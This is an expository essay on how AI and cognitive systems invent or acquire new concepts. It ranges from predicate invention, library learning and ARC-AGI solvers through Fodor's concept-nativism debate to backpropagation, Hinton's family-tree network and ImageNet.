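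Consider a program that has only the relations "mother" and "father". It needs four rules to say what a grandparent is:

- grandparent(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)
- grandparent(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y), father(Y, Z)
- grandparent(X, Z) ← father(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)
- grandparent(X, Z) ← father(X, Y), father(Y, Z)

The arrow means "if", and mother(X, Y) means X is the mother of Y. Each rule has three literals (relations with their arguments), so there are 12 in all.

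The first two rules are the same except for their last literal. The program can invent a relation, p, to cover the difference. It replaces the two rules with grandparent(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y), p(Y, Z) and adds two rules that define p: p(Y, Z) ← mother(Y, Z) and p(Y, Z) ← father(Y, Z). Next it looks for other places to use p. Putting p(Y, Z) at the end of the third and fourth rules makes them identical, so one of them can go. Putting p(X, Y) in the middle of the two remaining grandparent rules makes those identical too. This leaves:

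- grandparent(X, Z) ← p(X, Y), p(Y, Z)
- p(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
- p(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)

There are now three rules and seven literals, and p is the relation we call "parent". Cigol could not identify it as such, so it showed the new relation to a person, who could say whether it made sense and what to call it.

The person's approval matters because the new rules can make predictions that the old ones could not. If the program's examples had not included a father's father, the fourth rule would be missing, but the same steps would still produce the same three rules. The program would then predict that a father's father is a grandparent. That prediction is right, but a relation that fit the examples only by chance would produce wrong predictions just as readily.

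Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, noted that people still had to invent the intermediate concepts for every expert system, and credited Duce and Cigol with the first fully successful algorithms for inventing them automatically. They hoped to apply such methods to problems too complex for any human expert, such as the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has around a hundred million positions. They asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one long solution into phases. Three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly, so it would have been difficult to find a person to supply the concepts for a program that needed them.

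Cigol was also slow. By 1990 Muggleton had moved to a method that could handle large sets of examples. Sammut reports that this meant abandoning predicate invention, because nobody had an efficient way to find relevant new predicates. Some later systems, such as Metagol, brought it back by restricting the search to rules of certain shapes. In one common shape, a first relation holds between X and Y if a second holds between X and Z and a third holds between Z and Y. The program can invent one of these relations, but a person usually supplies the shapes.

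### Compression and its pitfalls

Duce's rule, that a new symbol must make the theory smaller, is still the usual test for an invented symbol. The saving often grows as the symbol is used more. Describing an ancestor n generations back with only "mother" and "father" takes 2ⁿ rules of n + 1 literals each. With "parent", it takes n + 5 literals in total, including the definition of "parent". For great-grandparents, where n is 3, the total falls from 32 literals to 8.

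A symbol that a program uses only once does not pay for itself. Suppose that a fragment of s symbols occurs k times. Naming it replaces ks symbols with k copies of the name and a definition of length s + 1, so the saving is

$$ks - (k + s + 1) = (k-1)(s-1) - 2$$

If k is 1, this is always −2. A fragment of three symbols must occur at least three times before naming it saves anything.

One reason to prefer short theories is that they have fewer opportunities to fit accidents in the data. If one definition shortens many separate rules, those rules probably have something in common. Minimum description length, a common version of the test, adds the length of the theory to the length of whatever is needed to reconstruct the data from it. This stops a program from choosing a very short theory that explains nothing.

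The test can still mislead. In the family example, the first step increased the number of literals from 12 to 13, and only later steps reduced it to 10 and then 7. A program that accepted only steps that immediately reduced the count would never have found "parent". Compression also exploits any regularity in the data, including regularities that people put there. Ptolemy's table of refraction compresses perfectly into a quadratic formula, but the formula is wrong. The test can also reject useful symbols. If a fatal drug reaction appears only once in a hospital's records, defining a symbol for it can never save as much space as the definition takes up, although doctors would certainly want a name for it.

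A theory's length also depends on the program's original vocabulary. If a program already had a single symbol for "bird or brick", it would treat that as a simple concept. A shorter theory is not always easier to use, because each new symbol gives the program one more option to try at every step of a search.

### DreamCoder's library of functions

Programmers compress their code in much the same way, by turning repeated pieces into functions. *Library learning* gets a program to do this for itself. Its best-known example is described by Ellis, Wong, Nye and colleagues (2021) in *DreamCoder*. The system starts with some basic functions and a set of tasks, each specified by examples such as input lists and the corresponding output lists. It then repeats three steps:

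1. It tries to write a program for each task. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions are likely to help, and the system tries the more probable programs first.
2. It looks for pieces of code that its successful programs have in common. It adds a piece to the library as a new function if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs.
3. It trains the neural network on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams", invented tasks that it makes by running random programs from the current library. The network thereby gets practice with the new functions.

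For example, suppose that one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both use "fold", a basic function that works through a list and builds up a result:

- fold(list, [ ], (x, rest) → cons(x + x, rest))
- fold(list, [ ], (x, rest) → cons(x − 1, rest))

Here "cons" puts an item at the front of a list. The programs differ only in that one computes x + x and the other computes x − 1. DreamCoder can replace that part with a blank and save the rest as a new function, which programmers call "map", that applies any given operation to every item in a list. Differences in how two programs are written can also hide a structure they share, so DreamCoder considers many equivalent versions of each program before comparing them.

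Functions in the library can call earlier ones. In one experiment DreamCoder learned to pick out certain items from a list, then to find the largest item, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the whole list. The sorting program would need 32 function calls if it were written only in the basic functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The invented symbols made it possible to find the program, as well as making it shorter.

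In another experiment, DreamCoder started with arithmetic, a few list functions, and numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight rounds it had found programs for 93% of the laws and identities. It had also added functions for vector operations and a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it reused for more than one law. This went well beyond BACON, since DreamCoder carried what it learned from one law to the next. But, as with BACON, a person had already decided which quantities to include in the data for each law.

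### Libraries written with language models

Large language models changed DreamCoder's first step, because they can often write a plausible program straight away. *LILO* (2023), by Grand, Wong, Bowers and colleagues, used a language model to propose programs and a fast symbolic algorithm to turn their shared parts into new functions. The language model then gave each function a name and a short description. The system solved more tasks than DreamCoder in the three areas they tested, and the names and descriptions improved its results. McDermott had complained that suggestive names impress the reader without helping the program, but LILO's language model reads the names when it writes new programs, and a function called "draw_polygon" is easier for it to use than one called "fn_27".

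Other systems left even more to the language model. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft, saved each working piece of code as a named skill and looked up relevant skills for each new task.

A growing library isn't necessarily useful, however. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that build libraries while solving mathematical problems. The systems hardly ever reused the functions they had saved, and their improved scores seemed to come from correcting their own errors and comparing several answers. By Duce's standard, most of those functions should never have entered the library. Library learning may still work, but a better score is poor evidence for it unless someone also checks how often the system reuses the functions it saves.

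### A symbolic solver on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance. But the puzzles all draw on concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and whether things are the same or different.

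*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests AlexNot, a program with no neural network, on the puzzles. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on those shared human concepts, suggest what to try. AlexNot scored 13.33%, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%.

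The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles each: a public set that anyone can see, a semi-private set that determines the contest's live leaderboard, and a private set that determines the final ranking. AlexNot scored 13.33%, or 16 puzzles, on the public set. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, the third of which ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, lists as 12.64%. That comparison is a little generous to AlexNot, since its developers could look at the public puzzles.

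Scores have since risen substantially. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in that year's contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring system, in which several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and a further step then checks and revises their answers.

| System | Score | Test set |
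|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public |
| AlexNot with the 2025 winner | 31.53% | Semi-private |
| Small neural network trained from scratch (reported by Faisal) | 35.69% | Semi-private |
| Frieder's program-writing agents | 87.22% | Semi-private |
| Fields Model, the 2026 winner | 91.25% | Private |

AlexNot is therefore far behind the best systems, although it is extremely cheap. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot's score shows what a search through hand-supplied concepts can do by itself. Frieder's agents also solve the puzzles by writing symbolic programs, but a language model suggests the programs, which are written in a general-purpose programming language.

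Systems of this kind also keep notes for later use. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of small video games with unstated rules, Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected rules, and reusable scripts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model described the games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. The model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% and 70.3% under similar conditions, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard version of the test with 81.2%. The shorthand is a clear case of a system introducing symbols that nobody had supplied for the task, although the model had already learned a vocabulary from a great deal of human writing and code.

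### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

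Lean and its base library, Mathlib, already existed. Mathlib, which Lean's users have built up over years, defines the complex numbers and the zeta function and contains a formal statement of the hypothesis. Anyone writing in Lean can add to this vocabulary. A definition names an expression made from existing terms, and a lemma names a proved statement so that later proofs can cite it. Lean checks that each addition is legitimate, but not whether it is a useful new concept or just a convenient label, so the certificate doesn't show how much Claude contributed to the vocabulary of mathematics.

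The proof's length does not settle it either. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed a second version of 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Better lemmas can shorten a proof that much, but so can removing redundant steps or letting Lean's automatic tools fill in more details.

Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize took such results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to require new ideas.

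### What definitions cannot add

All these methods define new symbols in terms of old ones, which limits what they can express. Suppose a family database contains only the relations "mother" and "father", and Ann and Beth have the same parents and no children. If we swap their names throughout the database, the facts stay the same. So any definition in terms of "mother" and "father" that applies to Ann must also apply to Beth, unless it mentions one of them by name. A program therefore can't define "elder sister" using only those relations, and someone would have to supply dates of birth.

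A definition that refers to itself can do more than abbreviate. For example, two rules can define an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, which covers any number of generations. Philosophers disagree about whether definitions can ever add expressive power in a deeper sense, but a self-referential definition would not distinguish the sisters either.

Samuel's program was better off because it had access to the whole board, and every property of a checkers position depends on what is on the 32 squares and whose turn it is. The concepts Samuel missed were among the possible combinations of these facts, and his program lacked only a good way to find them.

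## The argument that basic concepts cannot be learned

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people, like the family database, can recombine the concepts they have but cannot learn one that those concepts do not already express. A *concept*, in this debate, is a mental symbol that can form part of a thought, as "cow" forms part of the thought that cows eat grass. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in an inner code made of such symbols. His argument does not depend on anything specific to people, so it would also apply to a learning program.

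### Fodor's premises

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has to specify what the new concept applies to.
4. Therefore the learner's existing concepts could already express the new one, and learning never makes a language more expressive.

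Suppose an experimenter shows a learner some objects, which are small or large, red or blue, and round or square, and points out which are "daxes". The learner has the concepts "small", "red" and "round" and can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". It guesses that daxes are small, sees a large red dax, and eventually settles on "small or red". There are 2³ = 8 kinds of object and so 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing them into daxes and the rest. The learner could express all 256 before it saw any objects, and it used the evidence only to find out which one "dax" meant. Fodor called this fixing a belief rather than learning a concept.

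Without the concept "red", the learner can distinguish only four kinds of object. It can divide these in 16 ways, none of which is "small or red". To test the right hypothesis, it would need the concept "red". If it could define "red" in terms of size and shape, "red" would not be basic.

Fodor did not think this was original. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), a symposium transcript, he remarked that empiricists since Locke had taken it as obvious that basic concepts are innate. He was unusual in how many concepts he considered basic. In 1981 he argued that hardly any ordinary word has a definition in simpler terms, since so many attempts to find one had failed. "Carburettor" would then be as innate as "red", and experience would merely trigger it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) quotes him as saying of this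 conclusion, "I am not convinced myself." Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared us for every future invention. His objection is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong.

In *LOT 2* (2008) Fodor dropped the claim about definitions and extended the argument to composite concepts. At the symposium he had used the example of "bachelor". To test the hypothesis that "bachelor" applies to unmarried men, a learner must think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. By the same reasoning, nobody learns "small or red". Fodor did not conclude that every concept is innate, because people might acquire concepts in some way other than learning, in principle even from a bump on the head. He thought it more likely that people learn a stereotype and that the brain then turns it into a concept by a purely biological process.

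### Whether learning is always hypothesis testing

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer the argument about composite concepts with the example of a dancer who has missed a class. She watches the others perform a sequence of eight moves and corrects her idea of it several times, until she realises that she has left out just one. She then has all the evidence she needs, although she has not yet assembled the full sequence in her mind. Because she does the testing before she has the complete concept, learning it this way is not circular.

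Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different gap in the argument. Many models of learning generate hypotheses at random. A learner may stumble on a hypothesis that it could not have produced when it needed to, just as a poor darts player may hit the bullseye once without having the ability to hit it. Testing the hypothesis and keeping it would give the learner an ability it had lacked.

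Neither reply shows how anyone could learn a basic concept. To explain this, Margolis and Laurence reject the first premise. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time forms the concept "black swan" without testing a hypothesis, and a student can learn the concept "valid argument" from a teacher's explanation. Their example of a basic concept is "zebra". A person who sees zebras records their shape, stripes and way of moving, and attaches this record to a new mental symbol. People also tend to assume that the members of a natural kind share some hidden nature, so if the person learns that an animal is a painted horse, they stop applying the symbol to it even though it has stripes. The symbol therefore does not mean "striped horse-shaped thing", and the person never had to state a hypothesis about its meaning.

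Fodor replied that such a person has learned a theory about zebras and has merely *acquired* the concept. Ancient Greeks who thought that stars were holes in the heavens could still think about stars, so even a bad theory can give someone a concept by accident. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few accidental cases do not make every case accidental, and that the process normally and reliably produces a symbol suited to what the person has seen. Whether the process counts as "learning" hardly matters to the question of whether somebody must supply a program's symbols. The program's designers would have supplied senses that can pick out stripes and a readiness to create symbols for new kinds, but not the symbol "zebra".

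### How children learn to count

Carey (2004), a developmental psychologist, acknowledged that critics of radical conceptual change could point to the lack of a mechanism for it. She proposed one, *bootstrapping*, and used number as her main example. Children learn to recite "one, two, three" and further number words before they know what most of them mean. They then spend about a year learning what the first three or four mean, in order. A child who understands only "one" and "two" will hand over a random handful when asked for five. At about three and a half, children suddenly understand all the number words they can recite.

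Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, summarise Carey's explanation of how children learn number words. The child at first connects "one" to a mental picture of one object, and "two" to a picture of two. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the counting list goes with adding one object to the set, and extends this rule to the remaining words.

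Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the explanation is circular. To consider the rule, a child must be able to represent "one more than *n*" for any *n*, which is most of what the child is supposed to be learning. The first few number words would also fit a system that starts again after ten, in which "eleven" means one. Rips and colleagues concluded that children who never make this mistake must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers.

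Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model to test the objection. Its learner writes small programs that take a set and return a number word. The designers supplied tests for sets of one, two and three objects, operations for combining and dividing sets, logical words such as "if" and "not", a function "next" that gives the next word in the counting list, and the ability of a program to call itself. From these the learner can build:

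$$\text{count}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{“one”} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member} \\ \text{next}(\text{count}(S \text{ without one member})) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For three ducks this gives next(next("one")), which is "three". The learner balances how well a program fits the examples it has heard against how complicated the program is. Like children, it learns "one", "two" and "three" separately, and then jumps to the general rule. It can also learn number systems that start again after a certain number, if the examples support them.

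The model therefore answers the objection from Rips and colleagues, because its learner evaluates rival systems and reaches the right one without starting from the natural numbers. It does not answer Fodor's argument, because the learner could express the counting program from the beginning, using "next" and self-reference.

Das, Cheyette and colleagues make this criticism in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* and offer a model that invents a new kind of number symbol. Its learner detects that the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" both correspond to adding one object, and builds a new system around the pattern. This explains why extra practice with counting up to three makes the jump happen earlier, which the earlier approach does not predict. But the designers gave the learner a list of 75 candidate systems to search, which already included the final system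 and the stages that children are known to reach.

### What a language can express and what a learner can reach

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts that bootstrapping increases what children can actually use, but denies that it increases what they could express in principle. Carey (2014) replied that if having a concept only means having the potential to develop it, the claim that we have all our concepts from birth is "unproblematic, but empty".

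At the symposium, Sourabh Niyogi illustrated the ambiguity with an experiment. People dragged blocks onto one another on a screen, saw which ones lit up, and read captions containing the invented verbs "gorp", "pilk" and "seb". The blocks looked alike but belonged to four hidden kinds, governed by three causal laws. People who did not discover the kinds performed at chance when asked which verb applied, and thought all three meant "cause to light up". Those who discovered the kinds could tell the verbs apart. Niyogi pointed out that a developmental psychologist would credit the second group with new concepts, while a nativist would say everyone had the concepts all along, because everyone could have arrived at the right theory.

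Rule and Piantadosi argue that practical limits matter more than Fodor allowed. A mind that can hold only five symbols at once cannot form a thought that takes six. But if it first groups the six into two chunks of three and names each chunk, the thought takes only two symbols. Fodor accepted that such changes could extend what a person can think, but considered them theoretically uninteresting. They do matter in practice, because DreamCoder needed its invented functions to find a sorting program that it could have expressed from the start.

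To measure the difference, Rule and Piantadosi imagine several word processors. Each has an ordinary keyboard and can produce any text, but some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of *The Hobbit*. If the user must press *n* buttons in the right order, choosing that order takes log₂(*n*!) bits, where a *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

| What the program has | Bits the user must supply |
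|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 |
| A button for each of about 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 |
| One button for the whole book | almost none |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 for the sentences, but that figure uses natural logarithms and so is not in bits.) They propose the same measure for concepts:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

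T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is how much information the learner must still get from its surroundings. Anything that lowers R(c) counts as partly acquiring the concept, even what Fodor called fixing a belief. R(c) can exceed T(c). For example, relativity may take more information to learn than to specify because people are used to thinking in terms of Newtonian space and time.

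Fodor could accept every number in the table and reply that his argument was about the keyboard. But all four programs have the same keyboard, so the keyboard cannot explain why one program produces *The Hobbit* when someone presses one key and another needs someone to type in the whole book.

### Building logic from two operations

If expressive power has to be there from the start, it can come in a very small package. Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, uses *combinatory logic*, a system from the 1920s with two basic operations:

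- K x y → x
- S x y z → (x z)(y z)

The operation K takes two items and keeps the first. The operation S takes three items, applies the first and the second separately to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. With brackets for grouping, these two operations are *universal*, meaning that combinations of them can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Neither rule mentions truth or logic, but we can use K for "true" and SK for "false". K x y gives x, while SK x y becomes (K y)(x y), which gives y. So "true" picks the first of two items and "false" picks the second. "Not" then has to turn K into SK and SK into K, and this expression does so:

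$$S(S(SKK)(K(SK)))(KK)$$

Applied to any b, it reduces to b (SK) K. If b is "true", it returns the first item, SK, which is "false". If b is "false", it returns the second, K, which is "true".

Piantadosi's learner is given facts about how some symbols behave, for example that "true and false" equals "false". It searches for combinations of S and K that behave the same way, and prefers those that are short and quick to run. The symbols get their meaning from how they interact. Piantadosi reports that the learner came to represent logic, numbers, family trees, dominance hierarchies and a simple theory of magnetism, among other things.

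It is debatable whether S and K amount to a supply of concepts. A follower of Fodor can say they do, because every structure the learner ends up with was already a possible combination of them. The learner's preference for short combinations also decides which of these it finds first. But Rule and Piantadosi hold that basic operations need not be concepts, just as the bits in a computer file are not letters. They also note that the number of universal systems is unlimited, that some have only one basic operation, and that what is basic in one system is composite in another. Someone who supplies S and K has therefore chosen hardly any vocabulary. This seems the better description, since the same two operations would work equally well for a learner that never encountered logic or magnets.

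Universality has a limit, though. As Fodor argued at the symposium against another proposal, a structure's shape alone does not determine whether it is about rhinoceroses that fear mice or trains that run over people. A combination of S and K that represents which monkey dominates which could equally represent who is taller than whom. Rule and Piantadosi's claim that people have no expressive power left to gain assumes that concepts are nothing more than computations, so it leaves Harnad's grounding problem unsolved.

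### Whether a neural network escapes the argument

Rule and Piantadosi point out that a version of Fodor's argument applies even to neural networks, which do not use explicit hypotheses. The designer fixes a network's units and connections, which determine the functions it could compute under some setting of its weights. Training selects a setting, so it cannot produce a function outside that range. For example, no setting of the weights lets a single threshold unit with two inputs compute "one or the other but not both", and ordinary training will not add the extra unit it needs.

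Timothy Rogers and James McClelland made the case for the network at the symposium. They trained one on four sets of eight items. The sets shared no inputs or outputs, but the similarities among items followed the same pattern in each, and all signals passed through the same middle layers. After training, the network tended to represent items with corresponding roles in different sets as alike, even though they shared no properties. Rogers and McClelland argued that it had learned something that could not be reduced to the features it started with. They acknowledged that the result depended on the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rule and the similarities that the inputs and outputs already captured.

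Fodor's own test supports them on one point. He held that if you can think about something, you have the concept of it. Before training, nothing the network did depended on these roles, so it is hard to see how it already had a concept of them. Its weights could have taken the right values, but that is only the potential that Carey called empty. Fodor also objected that learned clusters do not combine as concepts do, since combining a typical brown thing with a typical cow does not give a typical brown cow. If he was right, the network has learned something less than a concept, but this objection is separate from the claim that learning a concept is circular.

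In 1950 Alan Turing considered a similar puzzle about how a machine can learn if its rules must already specify how it will respond to anything that happens to it. His answer, which Rule and Piantadosi quote, was that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" than the ones that stay fixed. In a network, the training procedure stays fixed and the weights change. At the symposium, the psychologist Alison Gopnik recalled complaining about nativists to a collaborator, who told her that anyone who puts any limit on what a learner can conclude is also a nativist and differs from the others only in degree.

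## How neural networks learn features, and what they are still given

Training adjusts a neural network's weights and can turn a unit that started out random into a detector for a feature nobody specified. The standard method is *backpropagation*. Several people found versions of it in the 1970s and early 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

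### Backpropagation step by step

In Rosenblatt's perceptron, learning changed how much each association unit's signal counted but not the unit's own wiring, which was random. Training a *hidden* unit, one between the input and the output, is harder because nobody knows what its output should have been. Backpropagation calculates how the hidden unit contributed to the errors at the output.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described the procedure for a network whose units form layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs yᵢ of the units below it by weights wⱼᵢ, adds them up, and converts the total xⱼ into an output yⱼ between 0 and 1:

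$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i \qquad\qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

Training then goes as follows:

1. Give the network an example and compute the units' outputs layer by layer, from the input upwards.
2. Compare each output unit's value yⱼ with the desired value dⱼ. The error is half the sum of the squared differences.
3. For each output unit, work out how fast the error would change if the unit's total input rose slightly: δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) yⱼ (1 − yⱼ).
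4. For each hidden unit i, multiply the δ of every unit it feeds by the connecting weight, and add up the results. The sum is the effect on the error of raising the hidden unit's output. Multiply it by yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) to get δᵢ, and repeat for the layer below.
5. Change every weight wⱼᵢ by a small amount proportional to −δⱼyᵢ.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and is the only input to two output units, with weights of 3 and −1. The first output unit should output 1 but outputs 0.82, and the second should output 0 but outputs 0.38. Their δs are −0.027 and 0.089, so the sum for the hidden unit is 3 × (−0.027) − 1 × 0.089 = −0.17. The negative sign means a higher output from the hidden unit would reduce the error, so backpropagation raises the hidden unit's weights from the inputs that were on.

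Over many examples, a hidden unit comes to respond to whatever combination of inputs is useful to the layers above. The weights have to start out random, because two units with the same connections and weights would receive the same changes every time and never learn to detect different things.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton tried the procedure on two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts using twelve relationships, such as "father" and "niece". One of these facts is that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

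The network's input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the twelve relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, the experimenter switches on the units for "Colin" and "aunt". The 24 person units feed a layer of only six units, and the twelve relationship units feed another six. Both groups of six connect to a central layer of twelve units, then to a layer of six, and finally to 24 output units, one per person. For this question, the network should switch on only the output units for Margaret and Jennifer.

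Hinton gave each person a single input unit so that the input would not show similarities between people, such as that Colin is more like his sister Charlotte than like Roberto, a grandfather in the Italian family. But the network has to represent all 24 people with six units, so it cannot keep a separate unit for each. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts, so most questions about them have the same answers, and backpropagation pushes their weights in similar directions.

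After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton then examined the six units that encoded people. One mainly distinguished English from Italian. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these features. They are useful because they support general rules. For example, if the person is English and in the youngest generation and the relationship is "aunt", the answer is an English person in the middle generation.

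None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which seems surprising in a network about families. Hinton thought this was because each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. He thought sex would have been more useful to encode if the relationships had included "spouse". The features therefore depended on which questions Hinton asked as well as on the families.

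He tested the network on the four remaining facts and ran the whole experiment twice from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these answers, because during training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

Eight test answers is a small sample, however. An undated re-run, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, averaged only 1.9 correct answers out of four over ten random starts, and four of the ten networks never fully learned the training facts. The re-run used a slightly different family tree and different units, so it is not an exact replication, but it suggests that success depended on the details. Its hidden units still separated the people by nationality, generation and family branch.

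### A symbolic learner on the same facts

Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, gave the same problem to FOIL, a program that learns logical rules. As Quinlan and Cameron-Jones describe in *Induction of Logic Programs*, FOIL starts with a rule that is far too general, such as "A is an aunt of B", and adds conditions until the rule covers no false cases. It then sets aside the true cases that the rule covers and writes another rule for the rest.

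To choose a condition, FOIL measures how much information it provides. Four people in the two trees have aunts, and each of them could be paired with any of the 24 people. That makes 96 pairs, of which eight are true. Learning that a particular pair is true therefore provides log₂(96/8) = 3.58 bits. Suppose FOIL adds the condition "A is the wife of C". Ten of the 24 people are wives, which leaves 40 pairs, and all eight true ones are among them. The figure falls to log₂(40/8) = 2.32 bits, so the condition gains 8 × (3.58 − 2.32) ≈ 10 bits. Adding "C is an uncle of B" removes the remaining false pairs:

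- aunt(A, B) ← wife(A, C), uncle(C, B)

In these families every aunt is the wife of an uncle, so this one rule is enough.

Quinlan repeated the experiment 20 times, each time training FOIL on a random 100 facts and testing it on the other four.

| | Hinton's network | FOIL |
|---|---|---|
| People and relationships | Supplied, as input units | Supplied, as names |
| Form of what it learns | Weights in a fixed set of layers | Rules with variables |
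| New features | Nationality, generation, branch | None |
| Correct test answers | 7 of 8 | 78 of 80 |

The scores do not show that FOIL was better. A learner that is right 97.5% of the time, as FOIL was, would still make at least one mistake in eight answers about 18% of the time. FOIL did have the advantage of a language with variables, in which a rule about A, B and C automatically applies to everyone in both families. The network had to learn that the two families were alike. (Whether learned features can do everything that variables do is a separate dispute.)

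FOIL managed without new features because the supplied relationships were enough to define one another. It did less well when they were not, as in the card game Eleusis, where players try to work out the dealer's secret rule for which card may follow which. One dealer did not allow a male card next to a female one. Quinlan had not given FOIL any relation for a card's sex, so it found an approximate rule about odd and even cards, which did not account for one of the plays.

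Hinton returned to the family trees with Paccanaro in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, using a different kind of network. It represented each person as a short list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's list into another's. The system learned all these numbers from the facts and answered every question correctly even when the researchers held back more than twenty of the 112 facts (counting each of Colin's aunts separately). On a larger, real family tree, it tended to list people as their own brothers or sisters, because it had learned "brother" as "son of the same parents" and nothing in the data ruled that out.

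In all these experiments, somebody had already divided the world into people and relationships. Hinton compared learning features with the work of chemists, who had to group very different-looking substances as acids, salts and bases before they could state laws about them. He noted that the task is much easier if someone supplies the right terms in advance.

### Image recognition in 2012

In the 2000s, most researchers in image recognition designed their features by hand. A popular feature, SIFT, divides a small patch of an image into 16 cells and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. A typical system computed these numbers for many patches, sorted the patches into types, and counted how often each type occurred. A learning program then worked out which counts went with which label, but people had decided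 what to measure.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the main test. Programs in its annual competition trained on 1.2 million images and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that worked directly from the pixels. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

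In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed a computer vision researcher who recalled that, at the announcement, specialists saw ten years of refinement "more or less thrown out the window". The network's first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles and patches of colour, similar to the features people had been designing by hand. Later layers combined these into more complicated shapes. Speech recognition and translation went through much the same change within a few years.

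The network's designers still supplied an important assumption. In a *convolutional* layer, the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, all over the image. Each filter in the first layer of the 2012 network covered 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it had 363 weights, which the network applied at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. Separate weights for every position would have required about 1.1 million per filter. Sharing the weights builds in the assumption that an edge in one corner is the same kind of thing as an edge in another. This is an *inductive bias*, which makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others before it is trained on any data.

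People also supplied the categories, though the network learned its own way of recognising them. ImageNet's creators took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and paid thousands of online workers to match pictures to the categories. The full collection has 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

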